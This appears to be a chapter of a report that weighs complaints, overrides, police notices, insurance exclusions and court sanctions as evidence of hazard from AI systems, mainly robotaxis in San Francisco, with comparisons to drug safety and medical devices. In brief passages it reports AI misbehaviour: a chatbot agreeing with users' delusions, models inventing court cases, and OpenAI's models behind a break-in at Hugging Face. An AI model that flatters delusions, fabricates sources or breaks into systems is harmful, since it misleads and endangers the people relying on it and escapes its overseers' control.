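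For mandatory labels in Allegheny County, the difference was roughly 10 percentage points. If the share of wrong labels had risen by 10 points, the override rate would have risen by only about 1 point, from roughly 34% to 35%. By a common rule of thumb, an analyst would need about 36,000 mandatory cases from before the change and another 36,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Cheng and Chouldechova's data include 1,494 mandatory cases over 20 months, so collecting each set would take about 40 years at that pace.

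For underestimated scores of 11 to 15, the difference was about 30 points. The same increase in errors would change the rate of disagreement by 3 points, and about 4,000 cases in each period would be enough. Overrides are much more informative when people can recognise the particular error, as screeners could when the tool missed a family's history.

The most important condition is that people have information that doesn't come from the system. A screener who sees only the score has no basis for rejecting a wrong one. She also needs to be judging the same thing the system predicts. Otherwise her overrides will include decisions like those in Douglas County, where a team could close a case for good reasons without disputing the predicted risk.

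Overriding a recommendation should also take about as much effort as accepting it, or at least the effort shouldn't change between the periods an analyst compares. If Allegheny County had stopped requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides in mandatory cases, overrides would probably have increased without any change in the scores. The number of recommendations matters too, because someone who sees a hundred alerts a day can't consider each one.

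The staff, the cases and the definition of an override should stay the same too. Researchers could see the change in Allegheny County after the repair partly because they could adjust for the details of each call. California's companies gave their drivers different instructions, used different routes and differed in what they reported, and no adjustment to the published totals could separate these differences from the quality of the software.

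Where these conditions don't hold, reviewers can judge a random sample of individual decisions, as Nanji and colleagues did. The sample should include recommendations that people accepted as well as those they overrode. In Allegheny County, 57% of the cases wrongly shown as mandatory went to investigation, and a review of overrides alone would have missed them.

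## What do complaints and emergency calls measure?

People complain only if they notice a problem, know whom to tell and think it worth the effort, whereas software usually records when a person overrides a system. Complaint counts therefore miss most problems, and the share they miss changes with publicity, the time of day and the reporting rules. Complaints are most useful for discovering hazards that nobody had thought to measure. In medicine and policing, they have also helped identify the people most likely to cause serious trouble later.

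### Were San Francisco's 92 incidents emergency calls?

In late May 2022, managers at San Francisco's emergency department began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking the road. Most of the cars belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that won permission to charge for driverless rides that June. When Cruise applied to expand, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and two other city agencies objected in a letter, SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), which counts 92 separate incidents between 29 May and 31 December 2022.

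The agencies described the 92 incidents as "reported to the City". They mentioned social media and news stories as well as emergency calls, and never gave the number of calls. In May 2023 they filed SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023), which lists members of the public, city employees, the media and social media as sources of such reports. The number of incidents that led to a 911 call is therefore unknown and probably lower than 92, although Vice's *San Franciscans Keep Calling 911 About Baffling Self-Driving Car Behavior* reported that people had called 911 about all of them.

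Even the total depends on who is counting and when. In the May filing, the agencies counted 101 incidents for Cruise alone from June to December 2022. The 92 incidents in the earlier count were unplanned stops that blocked traffic, while the 101 may also include other problems, such as erratic driving.

Of the 92 incidents, 88% happened on streets with public transport. About 70% happened on the 12% of streets that account for most of the city's severe and fatal crashes. These figures may partly reflect where Cruise drove and where people were watching. A car that stalls on a side street at 3 a.m. may have no witnesses, unlike one that stalls in front of a full bus. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), a companion letter, adds that many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stopped car.

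### What the firefighters wrote

Fire crews' reports are better evidence than a tally of calls, because trained witnesses describe what the car did and how they responded. At a hearing on 7 August 2023, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues said the fire department had written about 50 reports that year (*CPUC Status Conference*, 2023). The local news site Mission Local (2023) counted 55 a day later and published extracts. In one, a firefighter driving an engine sped up because a Waymo car seemed to be accelerating towards the engine's rear bumper. In another, a firefighter guiding an engine as it reversed had to move out of the way of a Cruise car.

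Most of the 55 reports dated from May or later, when the companies were expanding. In June the department also renamed the form from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Crews are more likely to fill in a form made for the purpose, so part of the rise may come from easier reporting.

Firefighters reported that they had to smash the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses, but Cruise said the car was already stationary. Vice quoted Cruise as saying it had driven millions of miles without a life-threatening injury or death. Cruise defended the stops that blocked streets, saying that an unplanned stop is an appropriate and safe response. The agencies replied that a stop doesn't demonstrate safe driving if the car created the risk in the first place.

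In September 2022 a Cruise car nearly collided with a light rail vehicle, then stood across the tracks for about seven minutes, delaying 140 passengers. Stopping may well have been safer than carrying on, but the agencies thought a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have reversed out of the way.

### Reports per mile

The city couldn't compare the companies with each other, or with themselves a year earlier, without knowing how far they had driven. Cruise and Waymo asked the state to keep much of this information confidential, so the city couldn't tell whether Waymo drew fewer complaints in 2022 because it drove better or because it drove less.

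The May 2023 filing lists 74 reported incidents involving Cruise cars from June to November 2022, and 372,544 miles under the company's permit for driverless testing. Adding the miles Cruise drove under its passenger permits brings the total to at most about 426,000. That is roughly one reported incident for every 5,000 to 6,000 miles. At that rate, a car driven as far as the average American drives in a year would generate two or three reports.

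There is no matching figure for human drivers. Nobody compiles reports from staff, news sites and social media on every taxi that double-parks or delivery van that blocks a bus. Even an accurate rate for robotaxis is hard to interpret without that comparison.

The monthly counts rose sharply in 2023:

| Month in 2023 | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 |
| February | 19 | 10 |
| March | 59 | 34 |
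| April | 57 | 30 |

SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023) describes Waymo's increase as six-fold and notes that the company had greatly expanded its driverless driving. But reports about both companies roughly tripled between February and March. Two unrelated driving systems are unlikely to have become three times as hazardous in the same month, so a shared cause is more plausible, such as more driving, bad weather or a change in how people reported. On 21 March a windstorm brought down trees and power lines, and the fire department wrote four reports, its most in one day. Publicity about the January letter probably isn't the main explanation, since reports about Cruise didn't rise in February.

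### After Cruise left

The DMV revoked Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). A human driver had hit her first, according to The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets*. With Cruise's driverless cars off the road, new reports about them could stop even if the software had not improved.

The total for all companies is harder to interpret because Waymo was growing. Driverless miles reported to the CPUC, the state commission that regulates passenger services, rose from about one million in September to November 2023 to more than two million in March to May 2024. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts robotaxi trips in San Francisco at 400,731 in December 2024. Waymo stopped publishing local trip numbers the next year.

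The city identified six reported incidents on Saturday 13 December 2025, which it considered a fairly typical weekend day. In March and April 2023, the two companies together averaged about three a day. Waymo had grown so much since then that reports per trip have probably fallen. But one Saturday is weak evidence, and the 2025 count included calls to 311, the city's non-emergency number, which the agencies hadn't listed among their sources in 2023.

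Cruise drew more reports than Waymo in 2023 and then had the crash that ended its service, so the complaints may have correctly indicated which company was more hazardous. But Cruise may have drawn more reports just because it drove more miles, and we can't tell with only two companies and no reliable exposure data.

### A blackout reveals the unreported stops

A week after that ordinary Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its cars in the affected area had stalled a total of 1,593 times for more than two minutes each. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) compares this with the city's records, which contain 42 separate reported incidents, or about one for every 38 stalls.

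The true detection rate s could be higher or lower, because a quarter of the reports mentioned several cars and the two counts cover slightly different hours. A two-minute stop at a dead traffic light may be harmless. Waymo said that 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 64 needed someone to move the car. If most of the 42 reports were about those, people reported a large share of the serious cases. The city couldn't check this because Waymo kept the locations and durations confidential.

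Of the 42 incidents, 32 were reported in calls to 311 and only seven in calls to 911. Bus and tram operators reported the other three, although seven of the 42 involved a blocked public transport vehicle. Staff who direct the city's public transport said they had heard of more incidents, but employees had put running the service ahead of writing reports. People may therefore report a smaller share of problems when there are more of them. Reports rose seven-fold from the previous Saturday, but the number of stalled cars may have risen by much more.

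Other records from the blackout show the effects more directly. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Counting each of these incidents as one complaint would give it the same weight as a complaint about a blocked driveway.

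### Low crash rates and blocked streets

Waymo's own figures show that its vehicles have far fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

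The IIHS study used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, so it describes older software, and it includes minor crashes. Its researchers also had to correct for a difference in reporting. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the rules could damage their business. Crash counts, like complaints, therefore depend on people's willingness to report, at least for minor damage.

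Cruise's record in 2022 looked worse. In the May 2023 filing, the city estimated that Cruise's cars had 6.3 times as many injury crashes per mile as the national average. The estimate is based on four crashes, so the true figure could be from about 2 to 16 times the average. It also compares driving on city streets with a national average that includes motorways.

A 2026 CNN investigation seems to contradict Waymo's good record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the news site SFist, summarises the investigation. CNN's reporters collected hundreds of incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and social media. Waymo cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews and driven into floodwater. Waymo replied that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its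 millions of rides.

Both accounts can be right. Based on the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have had about 50 serious-injury crashes over the distance its cars had driven by March 2026, while its cars had about three. Hundreds of blocked roads and near misses over the same distance would not change that comparison, because most of them caused no crash.

A robotaxi that blocks the road can also harm people who never touch it, and its crash rate can omit that harm. On 10 March 2023, two drivers collided while trying to pass a disabled Cruise car. A cyclist who leaves a blocked cycle lane may be hit by another car, and a patient may wait longer for an ambulance.

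To decide whether robotaxis are safer overall, we would need to weigh these harms against the crashes that robotaxis prevent. We can't do this with CNN's collection, because reporters looked for incidents and had no comparable sample of trips or human drivers. The collection is more useful for identifying what to measure next, such as how robotaxis drive in construction zones. A low average crash rate would not have revealed this weakness. After a rider described a Waymo car driving through freeway roadworks, the company suspended freeway service in the Bay Area in May 2026. The DMV's freeway ban followed in November, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

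### Emergency calls about sleeping passengers

Some emergency calls reflect a company's procedures more than the behavior of its cars. In December 2022, dispatchers in San Francisco received three calls about Cruise passengers who didn't respond when remote staff spoke to them. Police and fire crews went to each car and found someone asleep.

These calls have since become so common in Austin, Texas, that emergency crews there call them "sleepers". *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that the city recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months there. A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, but a robotaxi's remote staff can only speak through the car's loudspeakers and look through its cameras. If the passenger doesn't answer, company protocols often require the staff to call 911.

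Such a call comes from the operator's side, not from a bystander protecting herself from the car, so counting it as a complaint would raise the false-alarm rate f. A crew sent to a sleeping passenger still can't go elsewhere, and the call happens partly because the car has no driver. An estimate of the burden robotaxis place on emergency services should include such calls, but they don't measure how the cars drive.

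Waymo told CNN that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than 50%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how it cut them. Suppose that 1,000 passengers fail to respond in a year and that 5 of them are seriously ill. If staff call 911 every time, they make 995 needless calls. If they find better ways to wake people, they might make 500 calls and still get help for all 5. If they wait longer before calling, they might also make 500 calls, but help would reach the 5 later.

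### Police notices

Until 1 July 2026, police in California had no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation such as running a red light. Now an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must send it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review.

To issue a notice, an officer must have seen a specific act and matched it to a rule. This should exclude many reactions that come from distrust, such as a call from someone who dislikes seeing an empty driver's seat. The rules also apply to human drivers, so officers can hold both to a common standard. Because California now requires companies to report their mileage, the DMV can calculate notices per mile.

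Many hazards will still go unrecorded in the notices, because officers see only a small share of traffic and a robotaxi can create a hazard without breaking a rule. The number of notices will also depend on policing. If a city tells its officers to watch robotaxis for a month, notices will rise even if the cars drive as before. An officer who thinks the form is a waste of time may let a violation pass that another officer would report. The most useful comparisons will be between types of violation, or between robotaxis and human drivers at places where officers record both in the same way.

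### Under-reporting and publicity in drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete complaint data for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, they rely heavily on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects spontaneously. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with more complete records. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Among studies of specific serious side effects of specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

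People report only a small share of problems, and that share can change enormously, so regulators can't estimate the total by multiplying the reports by a constant. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes what happened in New Zealand when the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine moved production and changed the tablets' appearance but not their active ingredient. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, so the yearly rate rose about 2,000-fold.

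Drug safety researchers call this stimulated reporting, an increase in reports caused by publicity. In a later study of the same scare, Faasse and colleagues found that reports rose after television news items, particularly reports of the symptoms those items had mentioned. The symptoms may have been real, since tiredness and headaches are common, and people who hear that their tablets might be responsible have a reason to notice and report them.

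Publicity doesn't always have this effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, looked for it after safety alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found little sign of it for most drugs. A technical notice to doctors is very different from a story on the evening news, so an analyst should compare the dates of the reports with the dates of news coverage instead of assuming that every increase comes from publicity.

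### The reporting odds ratio

Regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they can't always calculate reports per patient. One alternative is to ask whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large part of the reports about one product. The reporting odds ratio measures this. An analyst sorts reports into four groups, here with invented numbers for a robotaxi company called X:

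| | Blocked an emergency vehicle | Any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about company X | a = 60 | b = 240 |
| Reports about all other companies | c = 40 | d = 760 |

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) = (60/240) / (40/760) = 4.75

Company X has one report about an emergency vehicle for every four about something else, compared with one for every 19 at the other companies. The odds ratio is about 4.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.1 to 7.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. An investigator would have good reason to examine how company X's cars respond to sirens.

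The ratio needs no mileage. It also cancels out some differences in people's willingness to complain. If bad publicity makes people twice as likely to report anything about company X, a becomes 120 and b becomes 480, and the ratio is still 4.75. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of real incidents that people report in groups a to d, then

reporting odds ratio = true odds ratio × (p₁/p₂) / (p₃/p₄)

The last part equals 1 as long as publicity affects all reports about a company equally. If a television programme about fire engines triples the number of reports in the first group only, a becomes 180 and the ratio rises to 14.25, even though the cars drive the same way as before.

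The ratio can also fall when nothing has improved. Suppose a blackout adds 360 complaints about company X's stalled cars, none of which blocked an emergency vehicle. Then b becomes 600 and the ratio drops to 1.9. Drug safety analysts call this masking, because many reports about one problem hide another.

The ratio also doesn't show which company is more dangerous overall. If company X's cars caused ten times as many problems of every kind, a and b would both be ten times as large and the ratio wouldn't change. The ratio can suggest where to look for a company's particular weakness, but an analyst needs exposure data to measure how common the problem is.

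### Reports about AI medical devices

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that use machine learning. *More Than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 66% described a hazard that could have led to harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events.

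Bad input is probably easier to notice than a bad conclusion. A technician can see that a scan is blurred, but a radiologist who trusts the software may never learn that it missed a tumour. The 82% may therefore reflect which faults people can detect as well as which are most common.

Lyell and colleagues also found that mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely as device faults to involve harm. This may be because users seldom report their own mistakes unless someone gets hurt. If so, most harmless mistakes are missing from the reports, which makes mistakes in use look more dangerous than they are.

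Many reports don't contain enough detail to identify the cause. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. The AI may have contributed to the problem in 25% of them, and another 35% contained too little information to judge. A device that uses AI can also fail for other reasons, such as a broken cable, so counting every report about AI devices would overstate how often the AI contributed.

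Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, counted 943 reports for 823 devices. Most of the reports concerned a handful of products. A device with no reports may be safe, rarely used, or wrong in ways nobody notices. The researchers argue that the FDA's reporting system, built for physical devices, is poorly suited to faults such as a model becoming less accurate when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data. A single patient's case would not reveal that fault, so a hospital would have to compare the model's accuracy across many patients to find it.

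### Complaints about ChatGPT

The gap between the number of users and the number of complaints is even larger for chatbots. In October 2025 *Wired* reported that it had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They dated from January 2023 to August 2025, and most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. A few alleged serious psychological harm, including delusions that the chatbot had encouraged.

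The same month, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. It separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent.

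Dividing the FTC's complaints by OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 would not give a valid reporting rate. The complaints came mainly from Americans over more than two and a half years and covered every kind of dissatisfaction, while OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide in a single week. The estimate also comes from OpenAI's own system for detecting signs of distress, and the company warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare.

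More importantly, the two figures count different things. A person who complains to the FTC about delusions alleges that ChatGPT caused or worsened them. OpenAI's estimate includes users who were already ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, according to the World Health Organization, so some users would show signs of psychosis in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on mental health.

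The few serious complaints are still useful because they suggest a specific way a chatbot could cause harm, by agreeing with a user's delusions, and OpenAI's percentage doesn't describe this. But they can't show how often it happens, because people in the middle of a delusion may see nothing to complain about, and few of their relatives would think of writing to the FTC. To measure the hazard, researchers would need to compare similar users with and without the chatbot, or examine how it responds in a random sample of conversations involving delusions.

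### Complaints that predict trouble

The strongest evidence that complaints can measure hazard comes from studies of people. *Patient Complaints and Malpractice Risk* (Hickson, Federspiel and colleagues, 2002) followed 645 doctors in a large American medical group for about six years. Doctors with more patient complaints were more likely to be sued for malpractice, even after the researchers adjusted for how much clinical work each doctor did.

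The researchers' model combined complaints with specialty, workload and sex. Given one doctor who was sued and one who wasn't, it assigned the sued doctor the higher risk about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from specialty, since surgeons get sued more often than most other doctors. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of bad medicine, because a rude doctor may attract both complaints and lawsuits while treating patients as competently as a polite one.

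*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) found a similar pattern in roughly 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers. It measured serious misconduct by payouts in civil rights lawsuits. The 1% of officers with the worst allegation records generated almost five times as many payouts as the average officer, and more than four times as much in damages. Many allegations are never proved, but officers with an extreme number of them were a much greater risk than their colleagues.

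These comparisons work partly because they involve hundreds or thousands of people in one organisation. Patients in the same medical group complain through the same channels, so the ranking of doctors can be right even if only a few per cent of patients complain. Analysts can also test the complaints against later lawsuits. They still have to allow for exposure, because a doctor with more patients or an officer in a busier district will tend to attract more complaints and lawsuits.

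SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) points out that a whole robotaxi fleet shares a single driver, so a mistake by one car may be one that all of them would make. A city with two or three operators therefore has only two or three drivers to rank, which is too few to repeat the Chicago study.

It could rank places or software versions instead. Four San Francisco locations, including the junction of Franklin and California Streets, had more than one report each in the agencies' first list. If the city knew how many robotaxis passed through each junction, it could find the junctions with unusually many reports per passage and check whether they had more crashes the following year.

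## What does it reveal when insurers, courts and websites restrict AI?

Counterparties know more about their own costs than about an AI system's dangers, so their restrictions are usually weak evidence of hazard. An insurer may refuse to cover a chatbot because it can't predict what the chatbot's mistakes would cost. A shopping site may block an AI agent because the agent competes with the site's own. Counterparties' records tend to be more useful than their policies. For example, insurance claims per mile driven measure harm directly, and a lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's brief has found a definite error.

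### What goes into a premium

An insurer builds a premium roughly like this:

premium = expected number of claims × average cost of a claim + expenses + margin

The margin in an insurance premium covers the insurer's profit and the risk that its estimate of claims is wrong. Only the part of the premium that covers expected claims depends directly on how the AI system behaves, and that part includes only losses that the policy covers and someone claims for.

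When a client is new, the insurer has to rely on the record of similar clients. Actuaries give the client's own record more weight as it grows, which they call credibility weighting:

estimated claim rate = Z × client's own rate + (1 − Z) × rate of similar clients

In a common version, Z = m/(m + k), where m is the distance driven and k is larger when individual records are noisy or clients are similar. Suppose ordinary fleets have 1 injury claim per million miles, a robotaxi fleet has 0.1, and k is 10 million miles. The insurer would estimate the robotaxi fleet's rate at 0.55 claims per million miles after 10 million miles and one claim, and at 0.19 after 90 million miles and nine claims. The claims part of the premium would fall by about two thirds, although the cars drove equally well throughout.

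*Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that insurers have begun to price robotaxis by the mile. This makes premiums easier to compare, because they already account for how far each vehicle drives. But many insurers don't think they know enough to set a separate price for automated driving. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an American insurers' association wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

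### Why insurers exclude AI

Most standard liability policies don't mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. For some policies, the insurer W.R. Berkley had already drafted an even broader exclusion, which applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI.

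More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS. The report recommends independent checks of AI systems, an approach that its funder, Fathom, promotes. The report's account of the filings is still useful, but there are three reasons not to treat the filings as 60 warnings about AI.

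First, an insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Insurers file early partly because approval takes time. AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no plans to apply it.

Second, the filings aren't independent. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions in the first months of 2026, and their wording drew heavily on ISO's. Dozens of companies that adopt one template provide much less evidence than dozens that examine AI separately and reach the same conclusion.

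Third, a regulator's approval doesn't mean that the regulator considers AI dangerous. State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites, while Big “I” gives an approval rate of just over 41%. The figures may cover different filings, and many in the second set were probably still pending, since regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of those. They objected mostly to wording, such as missing definitions or overly broad exclusions.

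Insurers have reason to be cautious because one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. Expected claims are $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 1 in 500. If all the clients use the same model and it fails for everyone or no one, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The hazard to each client is the same in both cases, but only the second could bankrupt the insurer.

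The filings fit this concern. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a client's ordinary cover runs out. Insurers that sell those policies care mostly about rare, very large losses.

Uncertainty also affects insurers' decisions. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found three main problems, which were the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much less insurers know about the risk than their clients do. The frequency of losses was not among them. In a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market, most answers rested on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI.

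Past losses are also hard to use because they vary so widely. CSIS lists a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million fraud in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate executives of the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a claim that it had copied pirated books. CSIS attributes all three to systems that confidently generate false content, but that describes only the Air Canada case. An average of such different losses would give an insurer little information about the next chatbot.

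Insurers also worry about lawsuits, many of which don't involve physical danger. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of cases. Another 10% were "personal injury" claims, which in this study meant harms such as privacy violations. The growth figure also doesn't account for changes in how much people used AI. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so lawsuits could have increased tenfold even if each use of AI had become less likely to cause one.

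A blanket exclusion can't help us compare systems, because the insurer treats a spelling aid and a medical chatbot alike. In the reaction-rate equation, s and f are both close to 100%, as they were for the doctors who dismissed every drug alert. The timing of an exclusion can also mislead. ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Six days later Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's models. The drafting was not a reaction to that incident, though it may have been good foresight.

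Prices set after an inspection would be much better evidence. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays out if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. To price it, the insurer has to estimate how likely the system is to fail. If Munich Re charged one hospital twice as much as another for the same cover on the same terms, that would be some evidence that the first hospital's system was less reliable. Such policies are still rare, and insurers seldom publish the prices.

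Competition can also push insurers towards covering AI, however hazardous it is. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions because these would make their policies less attractive to customers. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports the chief executive's warning that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". He may be right, but Marsh is an insurance broker and earns money by finding cover for its clients.

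### Injury claims against Waymo

While some insurers were excluding chatbots, others were competing to insure robotaxis. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that Allianz Partners, the insurer's assistance arm, will help develop fleet and liability insurance for Waymo's planned service in Germany. A robotaxi can kill someone far more directly than a chatbot that writes advertisements, so insurers' willingness to cover a system is a poor guide to the worst harm it can do. Robotaxis are easier to insure partly because car insurers have priced crashes for a century and can measure exposure in miles.

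Insurers can also use Waymo's claims record. The reinsurer Swiss Re has led two studies of liability claims against Waymo, which are claims by other people for injuries or damage. The first study covered 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims over that distance and significantly fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had.

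The second study, which Waymo (2024) published, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers adjusted the human benchmark for where the cars drove. They also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver-assistance features:

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with recent cars |
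|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that all four reductions were statistically significant. But there were only two injury claims, so the size of the reduction in injury claims is uncertain. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the data fit a reduction of anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The first study, which found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, provided even weaker evidence. At the later study's rate, human drivers would have had about four injury claims over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they were would have had about a 2% chance of having none.

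These claims measure actual harm for which someone held Waymo responsible, whereas Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi, the crash appears in Waymo's counts but usually doesn't lead to a successful claim against the company.

Claims also depend on people's behaviour. An injured cyclist may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, or less willing if the robotaxi's cameras show that she was at fault. People are also unlikely to claim for a blocked street or a delayed bus. The Swiss Re studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom caused insured harm, but like crash counts, they leave out harm that other road users prevented.

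### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the plaintiff's lawyers $5,000.

Some judges responded with new rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its output. The federal appeals court for the same region proposed a similar rule but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. Lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, so a court could worry about invented cases and still see no need for a special rule. The number of courts with such rules is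 therefore a poor measure of how often AI invents cases.

The errors themselves are better evidence, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. An opposing lawyer has the skill and a strong motive to check, since exposing an invented case can damage the other side's argument and credibility. The false-alarm rate f should be very low, because a lawyer who says that a real case doesn't exist can easily be proved wrong.

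The detection rate s is harder to estimate. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that address invented material had grown to hundreds of cases by the end of 2025. It records which party relied on AI and what penalty followed, but it doesn't systematically record who noticed the error, so we can't say what share of the errors opposing lawyers found.

Courts don't catch every invented citation. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York couldn't find a case cited in a lawyer's brief and ordered her to produce it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of a dispute found a brief's citations persuasive until he tried to read the cases. He wrote that he had almost included the false material in an order. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge signed an order that relied on invented cases, and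 an appeals court later cancelled it.

Whether an error is caught probably depends on the opposing party. Someone without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, and an undefended claim has no opponent to check it. A real case that the AI has misdescribed is harder to spot than an invented one, because the lawyer has to read the case to notice the error. The database omits errors that one lawyer quietly corrects after a call from another. No one knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI, so a rise in recorded cases could mean more errors, more use or more checking.

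### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws. They ended the payments in January 2026 because they were receiving too many worthless AI-written reports, each of which took time to read and disprove.

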